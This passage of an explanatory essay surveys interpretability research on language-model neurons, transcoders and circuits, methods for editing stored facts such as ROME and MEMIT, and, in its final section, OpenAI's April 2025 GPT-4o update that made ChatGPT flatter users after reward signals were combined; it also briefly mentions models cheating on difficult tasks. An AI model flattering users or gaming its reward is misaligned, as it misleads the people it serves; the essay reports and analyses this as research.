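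The strongest evidence comes from comparing networks of different sizes. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts together, smaller networks should contain stranger mixtures of concepts. Cammarata trained versions of a network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones had broader concepts instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for particular kinds.

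He proposes that the mixtures that remain in language models come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related functions one after another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who examined the neuron only after training might think it responded to both "iy" and "do it yourself" by accident.

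With enough imagination, people can connect almost any two concepts by a chain like this. Following neurons during training is a fairer test, because the intermediate step has to appear at the right time. Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever he has looked, including in the least readable neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1.

If he is right, this would help engineers a lot. Neurons are already in the model, so everyone who studies the same copy finds the same ones. Engineers can read them without a reconstruction step and change their weights directly.

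### What the 90 percent figure counts

Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of the model's "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the other 2 to 4 percent.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In most current language models, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, the gate $g$ and the up value $u$, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a nonlinear function:

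$$a = \text{SiLU}(g) \times u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

If $g$ is 3, the function gives about 2.86, so the activation is 5.7 when $u$ is 2 and −5.7 when $u$ is −2. If $g$ is −3, the function gives only −0.14, so the activation is close to zero for both values of $u$. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so the two signs push later layers in opposite directions. This makes it reasonable to count the poles separately, but a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, then counts as two clean poles.

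The figure also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata's example of a neuron for the Titanic illustrates this, with invented activations of 10 for the Titanic, 4 for other voyages and 1 for steam engines. If an auditor ignores everything below half the maximum, she counts one concept. If she lowers the cutoff to a tenth, she has to decide whether ships, voyages and steam engines are one concept or three. Setting the cutoff by percentile gives different answers, because the top 1 percent of a neuron's activations may include weak ones if the neuron rarely responds strongly. Auditors also have to decide whether similar idioms in two languages are the same concept.

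The tools also make mistakes. An audit marked some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated because it looked only at the preceding text, but the neuron was often responding to "boat" coming next. When Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely, counting only strong activations, he found that about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He gives an overall figure because early reviewers wanted one, but warns against treating it as precise.

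The cutoff would matter less if weak activations hardly affected the output. Goodfire tested this in a companion paper the following month.

### How many neurons a model needs

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models divide the neurons of their feed-forward layers into many groups, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen experts to zero for every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

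Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped its activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions, but they found only a few modes in those neurons, which their methods could identify.

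One model is a narrow basis for a claim about neural networks in general. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The group allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token |
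|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, which is consistent with Goodfire's work. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models get larger, but the number of neurons needed rises about twentyfold. An auditor with a perfect label for every neuron would still have to work out how 286,000 of them combine to produce one token.

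Goodfire's figure also leaves out Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues did not remove any of that expert's activations. When inneratom-ai counted it, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8 percent in the chosen experts alone. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the figure to 12 percent.

Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from how tokens are sorted among experts. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai assigned tokens to experts with a simple clustering method instead of the models' own routing, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet tested this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

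### Transcoder features that are neurons

Learned features and neurons overlap. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the features of 13 open transcoders with the neurons in the same layers of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine of more than 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. An accidental match is very unlikely, because two random directions in a space with 2,500 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

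Neuron features were rare in early layers but accounted for about half or more of feature activations in late ones. In the late layers of Gemma models, their share of activations rose from 58 percent in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83 percent in the 27-billion-parameter model. They made up a smaller share of the dictionary, 6 to 37 percent, but were active far more often than other features.

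The neuron features were also much more stable across training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders from different random starts and counted the features that reappeared. For a dictionary of about 32,000 features, their counts imply that 94 percent of neuron features had a close match in the other run, compared with about 9 percent of other features. With a million features, the figures were 91 percent and about 1 percent. An engineer therefore has good reason to treat a transcoder feature as part of the model when it corresponds to a neuron. She has much less reason to trust the others, although some may represent real combinations of neurons.

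Neurons can also stand in for the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neuron activations and trained one linear correction to them. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original's than they did with a transcoder, although the transcoder rebuilt the layer's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders learn to reproduce apparently has little effect on the model's behavior. The neurons did worse without the correction, though, so the method relies partly on a trained addition to the network.

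Transcoders still have an advantage for narrow concepts. The researchers looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases and checked the text that activated each one most strongly. Transcoder features were active on the right phrase in 76 percent of cases and neurons in almost none, though neurons in one recent mixture-of-experts model reached 20 percent. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they were clearly harder to interpret over their full range of activations. This supports Cammarata's emphasis on strong activations and shows how much his 90 percent figure depends on them.

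### The objections

Cammarata's essay drew both enthusiasm and criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* paraphrases three critics. Christopher Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

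Potts's criticism was fairer in October than it is now. The essay was presented as a working hypothesis, and the companion paper has since supplied measurements. But measurements of single neurons don't resolve his point about the underlying problems, because most of the difficulty may come from how the neurons work together.

For the same reason, Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right. A person could label nine-tenths of the components on a circuit board and have no idea what the board does. Researchers have no agreed way to measure understanding, so Hilton's figure is a judgment rather than a result. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said that he had not reported a full solution, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

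His evidence also bears less on superposition than the essay suggests. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes neurons that respond to several concepts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Because neurons can greatly outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, their contributions would have to overlap there even if each neuron responded to only one concept. Cammarata may be right that engineers can read neurons without decomposing them first, but they may still need an autoencoder or a probe to read the residual stream.

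Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had discussed acquiring the company or forming a partnership with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The studies from outside Goodfire are therefore more valuable, and they support parts of Cammarata's case.

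### Labels, circuits and whole behaviors

Much of the dispute arises because people treat understanding a neuron as understanding the whole model. Researchers have more evidence that they can label neurons than that they can trace circuits, and the least evidence that they can predict a whole behavior.

There is good evidence that labels can describe neurons accurately. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. Given these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the activations its description predicted, they undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone in the range of strong activations. The descriptions also made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion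 tokens.

However, random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of a hundred, and a description of it is right 95 percent of the time, whether or not the neuron is active. Among 10,000 passages, the description would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. An auditor who relied on it to find every use of the neuron would spend most of her time on false alarms.

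A neuron's label should also cover what the neuron does to the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John. The neuron seems to have unrelated functions when judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

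Labels are already useful for some purposes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons chosen by their labels steered models about as well as trained methods. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but better than keyword searches.

There is also evidence of circuits for particular behaviors. Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) found that a computation can be described with as few neurons as autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits through neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026) searched for circuits without choosing the behaviors in advance. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, recorded which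 neurons most influenced each prediction, and looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly appeared together.

One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's most likely next word was "essential", but without the group it was "crucial". Across prompts that ended in "an", the model gave its most likely next word an average probability of 57 percent. Removing the six neurons changed that word's probability by 42 percentage points on average. When the researchers instead kept only those six and four others that are almost always important, out of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, the probability changed by 8 points. This is strong evidence that, within those layers, the group is responsible for choosing a word that fits "an".

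To find out how much of the model such groups explain, Shilov and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the original probability of token $y$, and $q(y)$ is its probability after the intervention. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90 percent, and we treat all other tokens as a single outcome with the remaining 10 percent. Lowering that token's probability to 30 percent gives a divergence of about 0.79, and lowering it to 70 percent gives about 0.12. A group of neurons had to meet three conditions to count as an explanation. Removing the group had to cause a divergence of at least 0.7, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in its layers had to cause a divergence of at most 0.2. Removing all the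 neurons in those layers also had to affect the output.

Groups of up to 128 neurons met this standard in at least one layer for 10.3 percent of new prompts. The figure fell to 8.7 percent when the researchers required at least four layers, and to 3.3 percent when they required at least twelve. Even these groups are only partial explanations, because the rest of the model went on working normally. Some of the unexplained prompts may depend on groups that the search missed, and others on computations that no small group performs.

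None of these neuron studies predicts a whole behavior, such as when a model will flatter its users, across both tested and untested situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. Shilov and colleagues took their prompts mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. A circuit that explains the model's grammar on those pages is weak evidence of what the model will do when a user asks for help with something dangerous.

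Even a well-understood circuit can be awkward to repair. Removing any one of the six neurons behind "an" does almost no damage, but removing several changes the prediction. An engineer who tested them one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered. Shone and Dunlap found something similar for facts. The neurons involved usually represented related concepts, so the researchers could interpret them, but they generally had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong.

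## Whether finding where a fact is stored shows how to change it

Facts are the simplest test of whether finding the responsible part of a network shows an engineer how to repair it, because a fact can be stated in one sentence and its correction checked with one question. Researchers call finding the responsible part localization. The repair is called model editing, which means changing a chosen fact or behavior by directly altering a small set of weights. Editing experiments often insert falsehoods, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris, so that a model can't pass by using something it learned before the edit. If localization doesn't help with a fact, there is less reason to expect it to help with something as diffuse as a habit of flattery.

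### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that needs three runs of the model. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model finish. The tracing effect is the probability this regains:

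$$p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one vector restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect came from feed-forward layers, not attention. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve stored information about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence. They also guessed that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, which later raised problems for the idea that a fact has a particular location.

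### The ROME edit

The editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats one feed-forward layer as a table. The key $k$ is the neurons' activations at the end of the subject's name. Multiplying $k$ by the matrix $W$, which shrinks it back to the size of the residual stream, gives the value $Wk$.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds its key by averaging the activations over 50 short random texts that end in the name. Next, it searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output. A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". Finally, ROME makes the change to $W$ that returns $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ and disturbs the table's other entries as little as possible:

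$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records which keys the layer usually receives, estimated from Wikipedia text.

Two dimensions are enough to see what this does. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself, and let the key statistics be uniform, so that $C$ is the identity too. Changing the value for the key (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (1, 1) gives

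$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The perpendicular key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1). But the key (0.8, 0.6), which used to return itself, now returns (0.8, 1.4). It overlaps with the edited key by 0.8, so it receives 80 percent of the change. If (0.8, 0.6) were the key for another Seattle landmark, the edit would also shift that landmark's stored location toward Paris.

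The matrix $C$ protects common keys. If it gives the direction (0.8, 0.6) ten times the weight of the perpendicular direction, the same edit moves that key's output only to about (0.8, 0.79). But this weighting makes the edit change the output of a rarer key. The key (0, 1), which the first version left alone, now returns roughly (0, −0.02).

ROME did well on the tests used at the time. Meng and colleagues built a collection of false statements called CounterFact, and after each edit they checked the edited statement, rewordings of it, and similar subjects for which the old answer should still hold. On GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for 100 percent of edited statements and 96 percent of rewordings. The old answer remained more probable for 75 percent of similar subjects, compared with 78 percent before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded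 on every edited statement, but the old answer remained more probable for only 40 percent of similar subjects. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote about him as a physician and still described the physicist Robert Millikan as it had before.

Each edit works in only one direction. After an edit teaches the model that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark, the model still needs a second edit to name the Space Needle when someone asks for Seattle's landmark.

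### Where tracing points and where editing works

Edits generalized best in the same middle layers that tracing had highlighted, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where facts are stored. But both results were averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the tracing and editing results one fact at a time.

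*Does Localization Inform Editing?* used 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly. For each fact, it measured the tracing effect at a range of layers, then ran ROME at the same layers and recorded how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit, yet edits within that range still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent.

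ROME's high scores can't fully explain why tracing did so little to predict whether edits would succeed. ROME averaged above 96 percent in every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures to predict. But Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with MEMIT and fine-tuning, and with other goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points.

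A possible reason is that layers add their outputs together in the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh a fact stored in others. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 3 to the score for "Seattle" (the numbers are invented). An edit in layer 6 that adds 5 to the score for "Paris" outweighs that without changing any of those layers. Hase and colleagues put the idea this way: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing shows where the model carries a fact as it answers, but an editor needs to know where a change will override that fact.

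Tracing was still somewhat useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. The experiments covered only short English statements and fairly small models.

Later work on newer models had similar results. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, fine-tuned one small part of a model at a time on 1,000 facts, trying 160 places in Llama 3 8B. The model learned the facts almost perfectly in nearly every case. Location mattered more for the side effects. Changing early layers worked best for reworded questions, while changing later layers did less damage to the model's general abilities. Yang and colleagues found the best place for each model by trying them all. It was layer 22 in Llama 3 8B and layer 6 in Qwen2.5 7B.

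### Why a successful edit is weak evidence of location

Researchers often reason in the opposite direction, using a successful edit as evidence of where something is stored. If changing a component makes a model more truthful, they infer that the component represents truthfulness. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* using Alpaca 7B, which has 1,024 attention heads.

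An earlier method used probes to pick the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, then added a "truthful" direction to those heads while the model ran. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this improved the answers. They also confirmed that doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness, which on its own suggests that the choice of heads matters.

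But the added direction came from the same activations that had been used to choose the heads, so the method may have suited those heads in particular. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for any given set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way worked about as well as aligning the full model, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. When they edited single heads, five of 24 picked at random also matched the full model, though none of the five had stood out in the probes.

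A successful edit at a layer can be weak evidence that the layer holds the fact. Suppose an edit works 99 percent of the time at a layer that holds the fact and 96 percent of the time at a layer that doesn't. Someone who starts with a 50 percent estimate that a layer holds the fact should raise it to only about 51 percent after a success, but lower it to 20 percent after a failure. To support a claim about location, researchers have to show that equally good edits elsewhere fail.

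Wang and Veitch studied one behavior in one model, and their result doesn't make all interventions worthless. Their edits could take whatever form worked best. When Anthropic's researchers swapped California features into the Dallas question, they used features from the model's own processing of another question, which nobody had trained to produce "Sacramento". The swap had less freedom to force the answer, so its success is stronger evidence than the success of Wang and Veitch's edits.

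### Facts that should change together

An edit can also change the fact it targets but leave the model inconsistent. If an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also identify Jack as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls such consequences ripple effects and introduces a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them.

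One of its edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling. Some of the follow-up questions are about facts that should change as a result, such as the professions of Prince's siblings, or the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Others test whether the model still names his real sister and the same mother. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded, and only questions whose original answers the model had known.

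Even so, ROME, MEMIT and a third editor called MEND averaged between 38 and 66 percent. They did well when a question used another name for the same person. They did much worse on logical consequences, especially for famous subjects, because a model contains more related facts about them that have to change. In GPT-J, ROME got 54 percent of these consequences right for randomly chosen facts and 5.5 percent for popular ones. In most of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined, the model produced a new wrong answer or a statement that the answer was unknown, rather than its old answer.

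Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", beat ROME by 29 points on a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters. This changes no weights, so someone has to supply the fact every time it might matter.

Newer editors protect unrelated facts better but don't solve this problem. AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that hardly affect a sample of the model's existing keys. *SUIT* (2025) tested AlphaEdit on 100 popular facts from RippleEdits and found that the edited model correctly answered every question that used an alias, but only 21 percent of those about logical consequences. It answered none of the questions that identified the edited subject through another entity, such as by calling Prince "the founder of Paisley Park Records".

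ROME's table suggests a reason for that zero. The edit responds to a key that the model produces when it reads the subject's name. If the question never mentions Prince, the model may not work out who the founder is until a layer after the edited one. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) identifies this "hopping too late" as one cause of ROME's failures. Writing the same fact into several layers nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions, but the gain of 15.5 percentage points implies a final score of only about 32 percent.

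Other methods try to change how the model reaches a fact as well as the fact itself. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), GPT-2 XL edited with ROME correctly answered 61.5 percent of direct questions but 12.5 percent of those that required combining facts. The paper's own method, which edits a circuit, narrowed this gap from 49 points to about 25. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) edits related facts together and improves on the best earlier method by 9.4 percent on questions with two to four steps. Its method requires a list of the facts that should change, and the score only measures whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one.

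The best evidence that knowing where a fact is stored can help change it comes from *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026). Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman has become a citizen of Japan. The model can state this, but when asked for the head of state of her country, it often names the leader of her old one. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B answered 30 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 54 percent of the same questions before any edit, when it could rely on what it already knew.

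Shi looked for where the second step of the question reads the country. Shi took the vector that the model forms when it reads "This is about Japan" and inserted it at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of" plus the woman's name. This largely restored the second step when done in the early and middle layers, but in the late layers it was too late to help. Fine-tuning had made the model more likely to output the word "Japan", but at layer 24 of 28, where the second step finishes reading the country, the fine-tuned model's vector was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38 percent of questions.

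The repair adds two terms to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + w\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}$ is the distance at layer 24 between the vector for "her country of citizenship" and the model's own vector for Japan, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ penalizes changes to the same vector for other people. Accuracy rose to 71 percent, higher than the model's accuracy with its own knowledge. When Shi replaced the target with the direction that makes the model output "Japan", accuracy was about 22 percent.

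This is consistent with Hase and colleagues. Shi trained small added matrices in every layer, using the location to decide what the weights should produce but not which weights to change. The useful discovery was where and in what form later computation reads the fact. The edits still had side effects. The model kept only 66 percent of its correct answers about other subjects of the same kind, compared with 42 percent after plain fine-tuning.

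### Many edits in a row

A model in use needs repeated corrections, and each one can disturb those made earlier. In the two-dimensional example, the first edit left the key (0.8, 0.6) with the wrong value, (0.8, 1.4). A second ROME edit can restore the correct value, (0.8, 0.6), but it also changes the value for the first key, (1, 0), from (1, 1) to (1, 0.36), which undoes most of the first edit.

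Solving for both edits together avoids this:

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&-\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}$$

Both keys now return the intended values, but as a result the key (0, 1) returns (0, −⅓) instead of itself. A real layer has thousands of dimensions and can hold far more edits, but overlapping keys create the same conflict.

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited Llama 3 8B one fact at a time. They used MEMIT, which calculates each edit without regard to previous ones, and AlphaEdit, which takes them into account. Both methods had failed by 2,000 edits. The models lost the edited facts and became worse at an unrelated task, judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. When the researchers calculated all the edits jointly, the model still worked after 10,000.

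Some of the error comes from the way MEMIT divides an edit among layers. It calculates the change needed in the last of several layers and gives each earlier layer a share of it. With layers 4 to 8, layer 8 gets the whole change, layer 7 half of it and layer 4 a fifth. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, inserted each share on its own. The last layer's share made the new answer nearly certain, while the first layer's raised its probability by less than 0.1. Changes calculated separately for each layer worked in all of them, which again suggests that the same edit could be made in many layers. Li and colleagues also proved that the largest possible error grows with the number of facts in a batch and the number of earlier edits. They instead change only the first and last layers of the range and calculate each change directly,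 which improved four existing editors by an average of 36 percent.

### Measuring what else an edit changed

Avoiding side effects also requires a test that can detect them. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard tests often can't detect these effects.

Most tests of model editing compare the edited model's answers with a reference answer, regardless of what the model said before the edit. Researchers put 2,000 test questions from ZsRE, a common benchmark, to an unedited Llama 3 8B, and its responses agreed with the reference answers only 33 percent of the time. Only 0.5 percent of those responses matched the reference word for word, since a strict comparison doesn't count "MIT" as a match for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

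A more lenient test gives the model the correct answer word by word and checks whether it predicts each next word. This rewards fluency, because after "Massachusetts" a model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whether or not it knows where the person works. Llama scored 37.6 percent on this test for questions it had got wrong. CounterFact's usual test checks only whether the old answer remains more probable than the newly inserted one, so it doesn't detect a shift to a third answer.

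Liu, Xu and colleagues then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT and varied the strength of its protection for other facts by a factor of 10,000. On CounterFact, the standard scores changed by less than three points. They also used a more direct measure, the share of unrelated questions for which the model's most likely next token stayed the same after editing. As the protection weakened, that share fell from 95 to 74 percent on CounterFact and from 83 to 29 percent on ZsRE, where the strict score rose.

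Comparing the model with its earlier version is the better approach, but this comparison covers only one token. It would count a harmless switch from "Massachusetts" to "MIT" as a change and miss damage later in the answer.

### What the newer methods repair

The collapse after a few thousand edits now looks avoidable. Liu, Liu and colleagues found a way to make edits one at a time and arrive at the same weights as a joint calculation over all of them. The method keeps a running summary of the earlier keys, which doesn't grow as edits accumulate, along with the original weights. They also proved limits on how large the edited weights can become after $t$ edits:

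| How the method treats earlier edits | Limit on the size of the weights |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | $\lVert W_0 \rVert + a\,t$ |
| Protects them | $\lVert W_0 \rVert + b\,(1 + \log t)$ |
| Matches a joint calculation | $\lVert W_0 \rVert + b$ |

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the edits. At 10,000 edits, the second limit allows about ten times as much growth as the third.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3 8B, the model gave the new answer 91 percent of the time. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5 percent after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5 percent after all 10,000. The weights kept growing within the limit, by about 25 percent in one layer over the same period. The proof that the result matches a joint calculation covers edits to a single layer, or to several layers that don't affect one another's targets.

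The model did much worse on other facts, giving the new answer to only 49 percent of reworded questions and scoring 8.8 percent on leaving unrelated answers unchanged. The second score was already only 11.3 percent after 1,000 edits, so most of the shortfall didn't come from the long sequence of edits. Some of it may come from the test, because even unedited models can do badly on such measures. Comparing answers before and after the edits would show how much.

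Yang and colleagues reached 100,000 edits with fine-tuning, which most researchers had dismissed as a weak way to edit. They traced its reputation to a mistake in earlier studies, which trained a model on one fact until it was learned and then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Making several passes through the whole list, as ordinary fine-tuning does, was alone enough to raise one method's success rate from 75 to nearly 100 percent for 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B. Updating the weights on small groups of facts, instead of single ones, then protected the model's other abilities.

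The method succeeded on 99.8 percent of edits when tested with 100,000 facts on a Qwen2.5 model of 72 billion parameters. The model's average score on general tests fell from 64.8 to 62.5 percent. To add a correction, the engineer has to train again on the new correction and all the previous ones. With Llama 3 8B, training took about 0.27 seconds per fact, so 100,000 facts would take seven or eight hours if the time grew in proportion. Yang and colleagues suggest adding corrections in batches where a delay is acceptable.

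This solves the problem of forgetting earlier edits, but only partly solves the problem of using them. The 72-billion-parameter model answered 57.6 percent of reworded questions correctly. After 3,000 CounterFact edits, a smaller Qwen model gave the new answer to 99.7 percent of the original prompts but only 11.8 percent of prompts that began with irrelevant text. Training on more varied wordings helps. Yang and colleagues did not report whether similar facts stayed the same or whether implied facts changed, and general tests of mathematics or translation would not show either.

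An engineer can therefore correct a long list of statements without ruining a model, but she can't assume that its answers will also be right about what follows from them. Shi's method does better on these implications, but most of its tests used a separate set of added weights for each edit, and the largest test combined 20 facts. Nobody has yet shown that it works for thousands of facts in one model.

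## Whether repairs to behavior last and stay contained

Developers worry most about failures that are dispositions, such as flattering users or cheating on difficult tasks. Unlike an error about a single fact, a disposition can affect thousands of unrelated conversations, so a repair may work in every case engineers test and still fail in cases they didn't anticipate.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the flattery to how the company combined the reward signals that score the model's answers during reinforcement learning. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened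 its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. To illustrate how that can happen with invented numbers, suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 2 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.8 points toward flattery. The candid answer still leads by 1.2 points with any one change, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.4, and training begins to favor it.

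OpenAI's tests of the combined update also missed the problem, because none of its pre-release tests measured flattery. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence, since people who give flattery a thumbs-up will probably enjoy it in a trial too. OpenAI released the update despite its expert testers' unease, and later called that decision wrong.

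The release was complete on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. OpenAI did not state why it chose this over a repair, but it had clear advantages. Repairing the new version would have meant working out which of several interacting changes mattered, training the model again, and checking the result with a test for flattery that OpenAI didn't yet have. The old version needed no diagnosis, and OpenAI already knew how it behaved in use. Speed also mattered because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

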